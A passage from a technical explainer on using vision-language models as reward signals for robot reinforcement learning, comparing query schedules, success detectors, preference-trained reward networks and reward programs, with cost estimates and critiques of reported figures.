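Wu and colleagues query their Large Reward Models every K environment steps and give the agent the same reward at every step until the next query. They tested this on ManiSkill3, a set of simulated robot tasks, by taking a policy that had already learned from demonstrations and refining it with PPO for about 768,000 steps at each of three values of K. The table shows the success rates after this training, with standard deviations.

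| Form of reward | K = 5 | K = 10 | K = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress estimate | 57.8% ± 3.7 | 58.9% ± 2.2 | 56.8% ± 2.7 |
| Comparison with an earlier frame | 57.1% ± 2.1 | 56.6% ± 1.2 | 52.6% ± 1.4 |
| Success label | 55.5% ± 2.8 | 57.0% ± 2.2 | 56.0% ± 0.8 |

The starting policy succeeded 55.6% of the time (± 3.3), and refining it with the simulator's own reward raised that to 60.7% (± 1.9).

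Querying every 5 steps instead of every 10 doubled the number of queries without a consistent gain. Wu and colleagues suggest this is because frames so close together look nearly identical. With a query every 16 steps (K = 16), the comparison reward left the policy worse than it started. They attribute this to outdated comparisons. If the VLM answers that the gripper has moved closer to the handle, the agent receives +1 on each of the next 16 steps, even if the gripper moves away again. A progress estimate should stay accurate for longer, because a task that was 60% done is usually still about 60% done a few steps later.

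These results are weak evidence for any particular K. Each figure comes from one trained checkpoint tested with five random seeds, so the standard deviations reflect variation in testing but not in training. Most of the differences lie within that spread. The clearest exception is the comparison reward's drop to 52.6%, which could still come from one unlucky training run. K also had little room to matter, since the simulator's own reward added only five points. The results suggest that K = 10 does no obvious harm to a policy that already succeeds more than half the time, but they don't show how it would affect an agent learning from scratch.

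The right interval also depends on how fast the scene changes. On a robot that takes 10 steps per second, K = 10 means one judgment per second, which is probably enough for opening a drawer but far too slow for catching a ball. Reusing each answer until the next query also repeats its errors, so one wrong judgment at K = 10 puts ten wrong rewards into the training data.

### One judgment per episode

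When the program queries the VLM only at the end of an episode, it sends the last frame or a clip of the episode, and the VLM returns a success label or a score. The agent gets that result as its reward at the final step and zero at every other step.

Using only the last frame takes the least compute, but that frame doesn't always show whether the robot did the task. *Vision-Language Models as Success Detectors* (Du, Konyushkova and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes tasks defined by a state from tasks defined by a behaviour. A final image can show whether a gear is on its peg, but not whether the agent hit a candle with a pillow, which is one of the instructions in the paper's simulated playroom.

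"Vision-Language Models as Success Detectors" cut each attempt into clips of about seven seconds, reduced each clip to eight frames, and asked a VLM a yes-or-no question about it. The VLM was a 3-billion-parameter version of Flamingo, fine-tuned on human labels. In the gear-insertion task, an episode counted as a success only if the first clip showed a failure and the last showed a success, so a gear that was in place from the start didn't count. In the simulated playroom, one successful clip anywhere in the episode was enough.

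The playroom rule makes false successes more likely in long episodes, because every clip is another chance for a wrong "yes". If the VLM wrongly accepts 5% of failed clips and its errors are independent, a failed three-clip episode is counted as a success about 14% of the time, and a failed ten-clip episode about 40%.

*RoboCLIP* (Sontakke, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) scores the video of a whole episode with S3D, a video embedding model. It reduces each episode to 32 frames and maps them to a single vector. The reward, given at the last step, is the dot product of that vector with the vector of a text description or of one demonstration video. Given only a sentence describing the task, simulated arms learned to close a drawer, close a door and press a button. The agents got no useful signal when CLIP scored only the final image, probably because a still image contains no information about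 motion. But CLIP is generally inaccurate on such images, so a current VLM might do better with the same frame.

RoboCLIP's reward was not always enough to finish a task. On harder tasks, such as opening a tap, the arm sometimes approached the object but stopped short, and the researchers had to fine-tune the policy on a demonstration that included the actions. They also used the true task reward to pick the best checkpoint, which would not be possible on most real robots.

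Even a full video can leave the outcome unclear. Lee and colleagues describe an attempt in which a robot had to put a toy monkey on a towel, and the video ended with the monkey held above the towel. Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a VLM trained on robot data, gave the attempt 5 out of 5.

The arm may also block the camera's view at the end. In their real-robot experiments, Wu and colleagues therefore took only half of the frames they scored from the last 60 frames of each attempt, and averaged the three highest scores. This average is less sensitive to a single outlier than the maximum, and it doesn't depend on the last frame being clear. But it would also give a high score to a robot that put the toy in the bowl and then knocked it out again.

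### Why a late reward takes more steps

Discounting weakens a reward that arrives only at the end of a long episode. With γ = 0.99, a reward at step 500 adds just 0.7% of its value to the return at step 1. Lee and colleagues limited their real-robot episodes to 70 steps and used γ = 0.97, so the return at the first step of a full-length episode included about 12% of the final reward.

Rare success is usually the bigger problem. Suppose opening a drawer has four stages: reaching the handle, gripping it, pulling, and letting go. If an untrained policy gets through each stage one time in five, it completes the task in 1 of 625 episodes. Suppose also that the learning algorithm needs ten rewarded examples of a behavior to master it.

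If the algorithm gets only a success label at the end of each episode, it needs about 6,250 episodes to collect ten successes. If a progress estimate rewards each stage, the algorithm needs about 50 episodes to collect ten examples of reaching the handle. The policy then reaches the handle every time, and the next stage takes another 50 episodes, so all four stages take about 200.

| | Success label at the end | Progress estimate every 10 steps |
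|---|---|---|
| Episodes | 6,250 | 200 |
| Environment steps | 3,125,000 | 100,000 |
| Reward queries | 6,250 | 10,000 |
| Time on a robot at 10 steps per second | 87 hours | 2.8 hours |

The success label needs 50 times fewer queries per episode but only 1.6 times fewer in total, and it takes 31 times as many environment steps. With a frontier model that reasons, it would save about $90 on queries and add 84 hours of robot time. Real algorithms don't learn in such distinct stages, so the exact ratio means little. The skill of the starting policy matters far more. A policy that started with an 80% chance of getting through each stage would complete the task in 41% of episodes, and ten successes would take about 24 episodes. End-of-episode rewards therefore suit policies that have already learned something from demonstrations.

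Chen and colleagues measured the cost of sparse rewards without any labelling errors, by training agents on a dense and a sparse version of the true reward. On six tasks, including opening a drawer and straightening a rope, both versions reached 100% success. The other four tasks were in the game Minecraft, and three of them showed a gap:

| Minecraft task | Dense true reward | Sparse true reward |
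|---|---|---|
| Fight a spider | 99% | 84% |
| Milk a cow | 38% | 37% |
| Shear a sheep | 67% | 47% |
| Hunt a cow | 58% | 15% |

Each average comes from only three training runs, and the standard error for hunting with the dense reward is 33 points. The figures also come from each run's best checkpoint, so they would not show whether the sparse reward slowed learning on the six easier tasks.

### Working out which steps helped

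An algorithm can recover some of the detail lost by asking the VLM only at the end of an episode, without asking it again. *DigiRL* (Bai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) trained a 1.3-billion-parameter agent to operate Android phones by tapping, swiping and typing. A typical instruction was to go to a shopping site, search for a product and select the first result. Gemini 1.5 Pro judged whether the agent had succeeded, using a few human-labelled attempts as examples, and the agent received a final reward of 1 for success or 0 for failure.

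From those results, they trained a value function, a network that estimates the chance of success from the current screen. Call its estimate V. The credit for an action depends on the difference

V(next screen) − V(current screen)

If opening the right website raises the estimated chance of success from 0.3 to 0.5, that tap gets a credit of 0.2. The full formula combines this difference with the final result, which gets more weight for actions near the end of a successful episode. The policy then learns only from actions whose credit passes a threshold. Another value function estimates the chance of success from the instruction alone, so training can focus on episodes where the agent succeeded at a task it usually fails.

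On web-shopping tasks, the success rate rose from 17.7% to 67.2%. A simpler method, which imitates successful episodes without crediting individual steps, reached 57.8%. On more general tasks, the two methods reached 71.9% and 61.5%, respectively. The gain of about ten points over the simpler method comes from both value functions together.

Each experiment used about 1,500 episodes, so judging each episode once would take only about 1,500 queries, which would cost about $36 for single images at the frontier price with reasoning. But the agent started from a model trained on human demonstrations. A value function can only learn from successes that occur, so it would not have helped much in the drawer example, where the first success takes 625 episodes on average.

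### Many progress estimates from one call

The VLM can also supply frame-by-frame detail itself if it receives many frames in a single call. Ma, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *Vision Language Models are In-Context Value Learners*, gave Gemini 1.5 Pro 30 frames from each video and asked what percentage of the task was complete in each frame. When the frames were in order, the model tended to return steadily rising numbers whatever the robot did. Their method, generative value learning (GVL), therefore shuffles the frames and tells the model only which one came first.

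GVL was tested by computing the rank correlation between its progress estimates and the true order of the frames. A score of 1 means the estimates put the frames in the right order, and −1 means they reverse it. On successful demonstrations from RT-1, a large robot dataset, GVL averaged 0.74. Estimates made by asking about one frame at a time averaged −0.08, no better than chance. On 250 harder tasks with two-armed robots, such as folding a dress, GVL's median was only 0.12, but it rose to 0.37 when the prompt included one worked example.

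Single-frame progress estimates have improved, at least from a model trained to make them. Wu and colleagues tested their model on simulated attempts by their starting policy. The correlation within each attempt between the model's progress estimates and the simulator's own signal averaged 0.58.

One call with 30 frames costs less than 30 separate calls. Under the earlier price assumptions, and allowing 300 output tokens for the 30 numbers, GVL would cost about $200 for the 2,000 episodes of the example run on a frontier model. Asking about the same 60,000 frames separately would cost about $264. With 500 tokens of reasoning per call, GVL would cost about $240 and separate calls about $1,440, because GVL needs the reasoning only once per episode. A worked example adds another 30 images to each prompt, but these images are the same every time, so caching makes them cheap.

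GVL's estimates are least reliable on failed attempts, which make up most of what an agent produces early in training. Ma and colleagues tested this on six simulated tasks for a two-armed robot, using a policy that succeeded about half the time. The correlations clustered near the top of the range for successful attempts but were spread evenly across it for failures, because the model could not work out the order of their frames.

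The correlation can therefore be used as a success label. Ma and colleagues counted an attempt as successful if its correlation was above 0.5. If the correlations of failed attempts are spread evenly from −1 to 1, about a quarter of failures will pass. With no worked example, GVL wrongly accepted about 29% of failures, which is close to that estimate, and wrongly rejected about 29% of successes.

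A dense reward also has to reflect lost progress. If a robot grips a cup, carries it halfway and drops it, the estimates should rise until the drop and then fall. The correlation can't be used to check this, because it only measures how well the estimates follow the order of the frames. Good estimates for this attempt would get a low score.

Ma and colleagues used GVL's estimates to give more weight to the most productive moments in human demonstrations of seven real tasks, rather than to train an agent online. With ten trials per task, the weighting improved performance on four tasks, made no difference on one and reduced performance on two. Those two, opening a drawer and removing gears, also had the lowest correlations, so it would be worth checking the correlation on a few successful videos before using GVL on a new task.

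### How often the judge is wrong

Labelling a failure as a success (a false positive) tends to do more harm than labelling a success as a failure (a false negative), because it rewards the wrong behaviour. Few papers count the two errors separately.

Du and colleagues report balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on successes and on failures. In the playroom, their fine-tuned Flamingo scored 83% on new attempts at familiar tasks and 85% on attempts by new agents, close to the 88% they report for humans, who sometimes disagreed with each other. On unfamiliar tasks, it scored 59%, where guessing would score 50%. For the real gears, it scored 94–96% on insertion and 82–87% on removal. A model with a balanced accuracy of 85% could recognise 95% of successes and 75% of failures, or the reverse, and an agent would learn quite differently in the two cases.

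In the same paper, policies trained with a slightly less accurate detector did almost as well at inserting the large gear. A detector built specially for the task was 99% accurate and Flamingo was 95% accurate. Policies trained to imitate the episodes that each detector accepted succeeded 33% and 30% of the time, respectively.

For the phone agent, Bai and colleagues reported an average error of 2.8% for their Gemini judge. This appears to be the gap between the overall success rates that the judge and human raters gave each agent, so false positives and false negatives cancel out. If a judge wrongly accepted 10 of 96 attempts and wrongly rejected 10 others, the gap would be zero, although about a fifth of its labels would be wrong. The figure is good enough for ranking agents but doesn't measure how reliable each reward was.

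Ma and colleagues report figures that let us separate the two errors. They gave Gemini 1.5 Pro the full video of each simulated attempt and asked whether the robot had succeeded. In their table, the precision, the share of accepted attempts that were real successes, is 0.33, and the recall, the share of real successes that the model accepted, is 0.73. These can't both be right if half of the attempts succeeded, because the model would have had to accept about 1,100 out of 1,000 attempts.

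The two columns may have been switched. Swapping them reproduces the reported accuracy of all four methods in the table to within two percentage points. If they were switched, the model missed two-thirds of the successes and accepted only about 12% of the failures, which fits the paper's remark that the model tends to answer "failure". But elsewhere the paper blames false positives for the poor policies trained on the model's labels. The figures could also be averages over tasks with very different success rates. Anyone using success labels should measure both errors on their own task, which takes perhaps a hundred hand-labelled attempts.

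### From accurate scores to better robots

Lee and colleagues designed RoboReward to rate whole attempts from 1 to 5. The main difficulty was finding failures to train on, because most robot datasets consist of successful demonstrations. They turned some successes into failures by keeping the video and changing the instruction, so that a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot became a failed attempt to clean the pot. They made others by cutting the video off before the robot had finished. The training set had about 45,000 scored examples, including some real failures.

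The researchers measure accuracy by mean absolute error, the average distance between the model's score and the correct one. Without the manufactured failures, the error of their 4-billion-parameter model rose from 0.85 to 1.45 points. The 8-billion-parameter version had an error of 0.67 on 2,831 test videos whose scores a human had checked, the lowest of 22 models. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini came second with 0.69, but the researchers had also used it to create and vet many of the examples, which may have helped it. The worst model had an error of 1.61. The frontier models in the test date from 2025, and newer ones may well do better.

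Accuracy also varied widely between robots and scenes. GPT-5's error was 0.28 on one group of videos and 1.37 on another, so an average over many datasets is a poor guide to how accurate a model will be on a particular robot.

More accurate scores led to better policies. In a simulator, Lee and colleagues trained policies on three tasks with reward models of varying quality, including an untuned one and several checkpoints from partway through training. The correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the success of the resulting policy was 0.83. In the same simulator, a trained model's success labels worked less well than its progress scores. Errors in the labels are probably the reason, because policies trained on the simulator's true success labels learned quickly.

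The real-robot experiments, which used one reward at the end of each episode, support the same conclusion. The table gives success rates over 20 trials per task.

| Source of the reward | Move the monkey onto the towel | Open the drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Human | 75% | 90% |

Gemini Robotics-ER had an error of 0.91 on the test videos, against RoboReward's 0.67, and the difference in what the robot learned was much larger. A 6,000-step run needed as few as 86 judgments. Even with a frontier model that reasoned about 16 frames each time, 86 judgments would cost about $6, so a more accurate judge is worth paying for here.

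A model that scores whole episodes well may still be a poor choice for scoring every few steps. When Wu and colleagues queried RoboReward every 10 steps in their simulator, the policy's success rate ended slightly lower than it started.

The mean absolute error doesn't separate false positives from false negatives either, but Lee and colleagues describe an example of each from Gemini Robotics-ER. It gave 5 out of 5 to an attempt in which the gripper slid off to the side and the drawer stayed shut, and 2 out of 5 to one in which the drawer opened. When they asked it to describe the videos, it identified the objects correctly but got the events wrong. It described the gripper closing around the handle and pulling in the failed attempt. Its description of the successful one ended with the gripper in front of the handle, before the drawer had moved.

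## Training a small reward model on the large model's labels

A small reward model trained on the VLM's labels can score every step, so the program doesn't need to reuse old answers between queries. In the example run, about 10,000 labels can replace 1,000,000 judgments.

### Turning comparisons into a reward

Most of this work builds on RL-VLM-F, the method of Wang and colleagues. On their simulated robot-arm tasks, it works like this:

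1. The agent acts, and the program stores every step with an image of the scene.
2. Every 4,000 steps, the program draws 40 random pairs of stored images.
3. The VLM labels each pair in two calls, answering 0 if the first image is closer to the goal, 1 if the second is, and −1 if the VLM sees no difference.
4. The program discards the abstentions (−1) and trains the reward network on the labels collected so far.
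5. The network recomputes the reward of every stored step.
6. The agent continues training on the new rewards, using SAC.

The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons, links these labels to a score for each image. If the network gives images A and B the scores r(A) and r(B), the model sets the probability that B is the better one to

P(B better than A) = exp(r(B)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

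The loss for each pair is −ln P, where P is the probability the network assigns to the VLM's choice. Training lowers the average loss.

Suppose image A shows the drawer shut and image B shows it halfway open. An untrained network might score them 0.4 and 0.2, which gives B a probability of 0.45. The VLM labels B as better, so the loss is 0.80. If training moves the scores to 0.1 and 0.5, the probability rises to 0.60 and the loss falls to 0.51. The network learns its scores from many overlapping comparisons, so nobody has to assign a score to a half-open drawer. It can fit those comparisons only by putting the images in roughly the right order.

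Wang and colleagues limit the network's scores to between −1 and 1. Two scores can therefore differ by at most 2, so the network can't give any answer a probability above 88%. This probably limits the harm from wrong labels, because the network can't become certain of them.

Recomputing the stored rewards matters because the early ones came from a network that had seen few labels. It mainly requires extra storage, since the program has to keep the images. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (Müller and Kudenko, 2026) kept 200,000 steps when running RL-VLM-F, compared with 1,000,000 for agents that did not learn from images. At the paper's resolution of 300 × 300 pixels, 200,000 uncompressed images take up 54 GB.

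### The labelling schedule and the results

Wang and colleagues used a different schedule for each group of tasks:

| Task | Pairs per round | Steps between rounds | Maximum pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open a drawer, push a ball into a goal, sweep a cube into a hole | 40 | 4,000 | 20,000 |
| Balance a pole on a cart | 50 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| Straighten a rope, carry a glass of water | 100 | 5,000 | 12,000 |
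| Fold a cloth | 50 | 1,000 | 500 |

On the first schedule, the example run has 250 rounds and 10,000 pairs, half the maximum. With two calls per pair, labelling would cost about $330 at the frontier price assumed earlier, or about $4 on the cheap tier. At 5 seconds per pair, it takes 14 hours if the program sends the pairs one at a time, or about 21 minutes if it sends all 40 pairs of each round together.

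RL-VLM-F beat every method that used embedding models on all seven tasks. It also outperformed raw scores from the same VLM, with the same number of queries and the same network design. On six tasks, it matched or beat agents trained on error-free comparisons, which the researchers computed from the simulator's own reward. The exception was cloth folding, the task with only 500 labels.

The researchers made the images easier to judge than real camera images. On the three robot-arm tasks, they started the gripper close to the object, centred the camera on it and made the arm transparent. They suggest that software could paint the arm out of real images. Even so, the learned reward was noisy. It rose and fell many times during a perfect attempt, and on the sweeping task it did not peak at the end. The agents still learned, so a reward model doesn't have to be smooth to be useful.

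### How the small network can beat its teacher

In tests by Chen and colleagues, a small network trained on the VLM's labels performed better than the VLM itself.

VLM-AR3L trains two networks on the same labels. One scores single images, as in RL-VLM-F. The other is a Siamese network, which compares two images. It converts each image into 128 numbers using the same weights, joins the two lists and estimates the probability that one image is closer to the goal than the other.

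While the agent trains, the Siamese network compares each image with the one from 16 steps earlier. The reward is +1 if the network favours the later image with a probability above 0.52, −1 if it favours the earlier image with a probability above 0.52, and 0 otherwise. The network makes each comparison in both orders, and the two results must agree. The agent receives the average of this reward and the single-image score.

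Chen and colleagues then replaced the Siamese network with direct queries at every step to Phi-3.5 Vision, the small open VLM that had supplied the network's training labels. Agents that used the trained network consistently did better than agents that used the direct queries.

According to the researchers, the trained network has an advantage because training averages out some of the VLM's errors. If the VLM is right 70% of the time on a certain kind of pair and its errors are independent, a majority vote over nine such pairs is right 90% of the time. Training a network on many similar pairs works somewhat like taking that vote. The choice of pairs may also help. The network learns from images drawn at random from the whole buffer, which often differ clearly, whereas images 16 steps apart can look almost the same. Checking both orders may also explain part of the advantage, since the trained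 network did notably worse without that check.

Training a small reward model on a VLM's labels can remove some of the VLM's random errors, but not the errors it makes consistently. If the VLM always mistakes a drawer's shadow for an opening, the small model will learn the same mistake. The benefit may also be smaller when a frontier model provides the labels, because it makes fewer random errors to remove.

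VLM-AR3L adds modest overhead. It labels 50 pairs per 1,000 steps, a twentieth of the queries that direct judging needs. The example run would take 50,000 queries, five times as many as RL-VLM-F. Phi-3.5 takes 0.38 seconds per answer, so labelling would take about 5 hours, compared with 4.4 days for a query at every step. Chen and colleagues report that a full run usually finishes within 24 hours on one NVIDIA L40, and that an RTX 3090 is enough to reproduce it.

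### Ratings instead of comparisons

*Enhancing Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning to Effectively Leverage Feedback from Large Vision-Language Models* describes ERL-VLM, a method in which the VLM rates one image or clip at a time, for example as bad, average or good. Every answer provides a label and uses half as many images as a comparison. Comparing two images doesn't show whether either is good, and the VLM may abstain.

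Ratings are harder to train on because almost every image early in a run is bad, and a network can fit most of the labels by rating every image bad. This probably happened with the raw scores for drawer opening in the RL-VLM-F experiments. To counter this, ERL-VLM puts examples of every rating into each training batch and gives rare ratings more weight.

ERL-VLM also replaces the usual logarithmic loss with the absolute error, because one wrong label can have a very large effect on the logarithmic loss. When the probability the network gives the VLM's rating falls from 0.5 to 0.01, the logarithmic loss rises from 0.7 to 4.6, while the absolute error only roughly doubles, from 1 to 1.98. In the ERL-VLM researchers' tests, this change helped more than the balanced batches did. With comparisons, it helped only slightly in their tests, and Müller and Kudenko found no benefit.

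The researchers tested ratings and comparisons with equal numbers of queries, using Gemini 1.5 Pro for both. On three simulated robot-arm tasks, with 10,000 queries each, agents trained on comparisons did about as well as those trained on ratings at opening a drawer, but worse at sweeping and at pushing a ball. The gap was much wider on ALFRED, a simulated household where an agent follows instructions such as "Pick up the tomato from the sink", and where 1,500 queries covered 20 tasks, or 75 per task. Agents trained on comparisons learned almost nothing useful there, while those trained on ratings did well and, at picking up and placing objects, beat agents trained on the simulator's own success reward.

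With the same number of queries, however, the rating method received more labels. On ALFRED, its prompt asks for a separate rating of every action in a clip, so one call on a 13-frame clip returns 12 ratings, while the comparison prompt shows two whole clips and returns a single preference. The experiment is therefore good evidence that ratings make better use of a small number of calls, but not that one rating is worth more than one comparison. The researchers also gave both methods help that an agent starting from nothing would lack, supplying three human demonstrations of each task and using about 1,000 of the queries before online training began.

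Two rating levels worked best for sweeping a cube into a hole, where the cube is either in or out, and three worked best for opening a drawer, which can be partly open. Four levels were worse on both tasks, and the VLM sometimes gave a finished drawer task one of the two lowest ratings. The ERL-VLM researchers recommend having the VLM rate a successful attempt several times before settling on a scale. In their check, its ratings agreed with the true outcome about 90% of the time for sweeping but only 65% for the drawer, and it did not always give the same answer when asked again about the same image.

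The limit of three levels may apply only to general-purpose models of that period, since RoboReward's five-level ratings worked well on a real robot.

### How many labels each round needs

Müller and Kudenko varied the number of comparisons per round, with a round every 4,000 steps. Their agents also receive the environment's true reward for reaching the goal. The reward model only guides them towards it, through a method called potential-based reward shaping. If Φ is the learned score of a state, moving from state s to the next state s′ earns an extra

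F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

If opening the drawer a little raises Φ from 0.3 to 0.5 and γ = 0.99, the agent gains 0.195 for opening it and loses 0.203 for closing it again, so it can't gain reward by moving the drawer back and forth. Any shaping reward of this form leaves the best policy unchanged, however inaccurate Φ is, though wrong labels can slow learning.

The table shows what they found on four simulated tasks, with the total number of labels for the example run.

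| Comparisons per round | Labels over 1,000,000 steps | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1,250 | Worst on all four tasks |
| 10 | 2,500 | Little different from 20 or 40 |
| 20 | 5,000 | Little different from 10 or 40 |
| 40 | 10,000 | Little different from 10 or 20 |

They chose 20 as their default, half the number Wang and colleagues use. Cutting the number of reasoned single-call comparisons from 10,000 to 2,500 would save about $200 per run at the frontier price.

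These results are a weak basis for choosing the number of comparisons per round, though. The labels came from Ovis2, an open model with 16 billion parameters, whose label accuracy on a separate test set was between 0.48 and 0.59 across the four tasks. On two of the tasks the labels were no better than guessing, and more labels of that quality would probably not help much. Labels may also matter less here than in RL-VLM-F, where the learned reward is the agent's only reward. An agent trained that way could need more than 10 comparisons per round.

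Shaping made poor labels safer to use. In Müller and Kudenko's main comparison, adding RL-VLM-F's reward directly to the true reward interfered with learning on three of the five tasks, while shaping improved on the true reward alone in all five. But many real tasks have no true reward. A VLM's success label at the end of each episode could replace it. This would take another 2,000 queries in the example run, and the guarantee would then cover only what the VLM labels as success.

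### Labelling stored data once

In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns from recorded attempts and never acts during training. The large model therefore needs to label the recordings only once, and every later experiment can reuse the labels.

Venkataraman, Wang and colleagues adapted RL-VLM-F to this setting in *Real-World Offline Reinforcement Learning from Vision Language Model Feedback* (2024). They drew pairs from the recordings, trained the reward network, used it to score every recorded step and then trained a policy. For their simulated tasks, they collected no new labels because they reused those from the original RL-VLM-F experiments. The table gives success rates for opening a drawer.

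| Source of the recorded attempts | Imitation | Learned reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 4% | 91% | 99% |
| A partly trained agent | 88% | 85% | 95% |
| An expert agent | 100% | 99% | 99% |

The labels helped most on the lowest-quality data. Imitating random actions only produces more random actions, whereas the learned reward can identify the few actions that happened to help. With expert recordings, imitation was already perfect and the labels added nothing.

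The researchers also taught a real robot to pull a sleeve up a person's arm. They had 485 recorded attempts totaling 26,158 steps, and asked GPT-4o to compare 4,000 random pairs of images. The reward network learned from a depth camera's three-dimensional measurements of the arm and garment, not from those images, so labels from a VLM that reads only ordinary pictures can train a network that uses a different sensor.

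On an arm-shaped mannequin, the learned-reward policy and an imitation policy both covered about 90% of the arm. On a robot arm with a less human shape and a different pose, the learned-reward policy covered 83% and the imitation policy 32%. Each figure averages 15 trials with three garments. The researchers didn't test another source of reward on the real robot.

At late-2026 frontier prices, 4,000 two-call comparisons would cost about $130, and asking for a reasoned judgment of each of the 26,158 images would cost about $630. For a dataset this small, the reward network saves only about $500, and a researcher could afford to try both methods.

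Venkataraman and colleagues also examined GPT-4o's errors. It sometimes missed that the robot was still holding the garment and treated the person as already dressed, and once it described a hanger that wasn't there. Labels were unreliable for images from neighbouring moments, so the researchers compared only images far enough apart in time.

### Training the policy without a reward model

With stored data, a program can even skip the reward network. Luu, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback Without Reward Modeling*, present PLARE, which trains the policy directly on the VLM's preferences. It gives the VLM two clips, each reduced to its first, middle and last frames, and asks which is better. PLARE then uses a formula like Bradley-Terry's, but the score of a clip depends on the policy itself. In simplified form,

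score = α × Σ γᵗ ln π(aₜ | sₜ)

where π(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability that the policy gives to the recorded action aₜ in state sₜ, and α is a constant. The loss falls when the policy makes the actions in the preferred clip more likely than those in the other one.

Three frames were a compromise between a single frame, which shows too little of what the robot did, and 30, which made queries much slower. Labelling 10,000 pairs took about 10 hours, or 3.6 seconds per pair. The frames were 200 × 200 pixels, so at the frontier price the six frames in a pair cost less than the two 512 × 512 images assumed for RL-VLM-F.

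On four simulated tasks, PLARE had an average success rate of 70.0%, compared with 61.7% for RL-VLM-F trained on the same preferences and 51.9% for imitation. Error-free labels would have raised PLARE to 78.3%. Luu and colleagues tuned one training setting separately for each task, but PLARE still averaged 68.7% with a single value for all four. Training also took 0.4 hours instead of 1.3, a small saving next to 10 hours of labelling.

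Abstentions ranged from 3% of pairs for opening a drawer to 36% for sliding a plate. On the plate task, each usable label therefore cost about 55% more than a single query. Discarding the abstentions produced slightly better policies on all four tasks than treating them as ties.

PLARE produces only a policy, so it cannot score new attempts. A reward network can score attempts the robot makes later, and an agent can keep learning from those scores. Improving a PLARE policy with new attempts requires new labels from the VLM, so PLARE suits a fixed dataset better than a run like the example run.

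### Where the small network fails

A reward network can be badly wrong about images unlike any in its training data. Suppose the agent first opens the drawer at step 300,000. If the network was trained only on images of shut drawers, its score for the open one is unreliable, and a low score will teach the agent to shut the drawer again. The VLM would recognise the open drawer, but only if the program sends it the image.

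Drawing pairs at random makes this problem worse as a run gets longer. If the program keeps every image, those from the latest 4,000 steps make up 0.4% of the total by the end of the example run. About three out of four rounds of 40 pairs would then contain no image from those steps. Choosing pairs more deliberately or keeping fewer old images can help. The program can also reach its maximum number of labels too early. On the cloth-folding schedule, it uses its last label after 10,000 steps, and the network has to score everything after that without further labels.

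A second problem is that the scores shift when the network retrains. Chen and colleagues scored the same perfect attempt with the networks from steps 512,000 and 942,000 and got very different rewards. This is partly because the Bradley-Terry formula depends only on the difference between two scores. Adding 0.3 to every score leaves the loss unchanged, so the labels don't determine the overall level.

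Recomputing the stored rewards keeps them consistent with each other, but the agent trained its value function on the old rewards and has to relearn it after each large shift in the rewards. The Siamese network's rewards were steadier because it predicts whether the scene has improved and doesn't need to give each image a fixed score.

Some tasks have no single ordering of states. Chen and colleagues built a simple one in which the agent must keep moving clockwise around a ring. Moving from north to east counts as progress, as does moving from east to south, south to west, and west to north. No set of scores can satisfy all four comparisons, because north would have to score higher than itself. The Bradley-Terry loss is lowest when every point has the same score, which gives the agent no information about which way to move. The network that scores single images failed on this task, and the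 Siamese network succeeded.

On the four Minecraft tasks, which are longer and more varied than the robot-arm tasks, using both networks worked better than using only the one that scores single images. The figures are again best-checkpoint success rates from three runs.

| Minecraft task | RL-VLM-F | VLM-AR3L |
|---|---|---|
| Fight a spider | 53% | 85% |
| Milk a cow | 50% | 95% |
| Shear a sheep | 47% | 70% |
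| Hunt a cow | 29% | 52% |

RL-VLM-F's results varied widely between runs, with standard errors of 22 to 38 points, so the size of each gap is uncertain. Both methods reached 100% on the six simpler tasks.

Rewards for progress can create their own loophole. If an agent opened a drawer slowly over 100 steps, the Siamese network could give it +1 for most of them. If the agent then slammed the drawer shut, it would receive −1 for only about 20 steps, because the network looks back just 16 steps, and it could start again. Holding the drawer open would earn nothing from this network. VLM-AR3L's single-image score counters the loophole by rewarding the agent for keeping the drawer open, and Chen and colleagues don't report any agent exploiting it. The loophole remains a risk when progress rewards are used alone.

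### When the VLM writes the reward as a program

The VLM can also write a program that computes the reward, after which training needs no further queries. Venuto, Islam and colleagues (2024) did this with GPT-4 in *Code as Reward*. They showed the model images of the start and of the finished task, then asked it to identify the task, list the relevant objects and divide the task into smaller ones. For each smaller task, the model wrote a program that finds the objects in the image and checks whether the agent has finished it.

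Before training, the researchers test these programs on 2 expert attempts and 100 random ones. Each program must report success on both expert attempts and on at most a small share of the random ones. If a program fails, they ask GPT-4 to rewrite it. The programs that pass add a reward for each smaller task to the environment's reward, so the agent gets some credit before it completes the whole task.

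The random attempts are meant to catch programs that are too easy to satisfy. GPT-5.3's program for the shirt-folding video rewarded any movement, and the random attempts would probably have caught it because they contain plenty of movement. They are less likely to catch shortcuts that take skill to find. A trained agent can reach situations that appear in neither the expert nor the random attempts, and a program that passed the test may still reward the wrong behavior there.

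The cost barely depends on the length of the run, because the same program could score a million steps or a billion. Venuto and colleagues used GPT-4's web interface, with a $20 monthly subscription, and assembled the finished programs by hand. Through an API, even 100,000 output tokens of code and reasoning would cost about $4 at the frontier price.

A reward program is limited by the information it can read, and a real robot has no simulator variables. Venuto and colleagues' programs read images instead, but they have to recognise objects by rules written in advance. A rule that finds a drawer by its green colour could fail when the lighting changes or another green object enters the picture.

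Cloth remains especially difficult for reward programs. In the dressing experiment, the researchers couldn't reliably track even a few chosen points on the garment, so a program would have had no dependable positions to use. A network trained on 4,000 comparisons did not require these positions.

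## Choosing which pairs of images to send for labelling

A run that has stored 100,000 images contains about 5 billion possible pairs, but the program sends only a few thousand of them for labelling. RL-VLM-F, Müller and Kudenko, and *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs, 2026) all draw those pairs at random.

Sampling pairs at random wastes queries. Many pairs are too alike to judge. Early in a drawer-opening run, for example, nearly every image shows a shut drawer with the arm near it, so the VLM often abstains. Other pairs are easy to judge but add little to what the reward network has already learned, such as another comparison of an open drawer with a shut one when the network already scores the open drawer well above the shut one.

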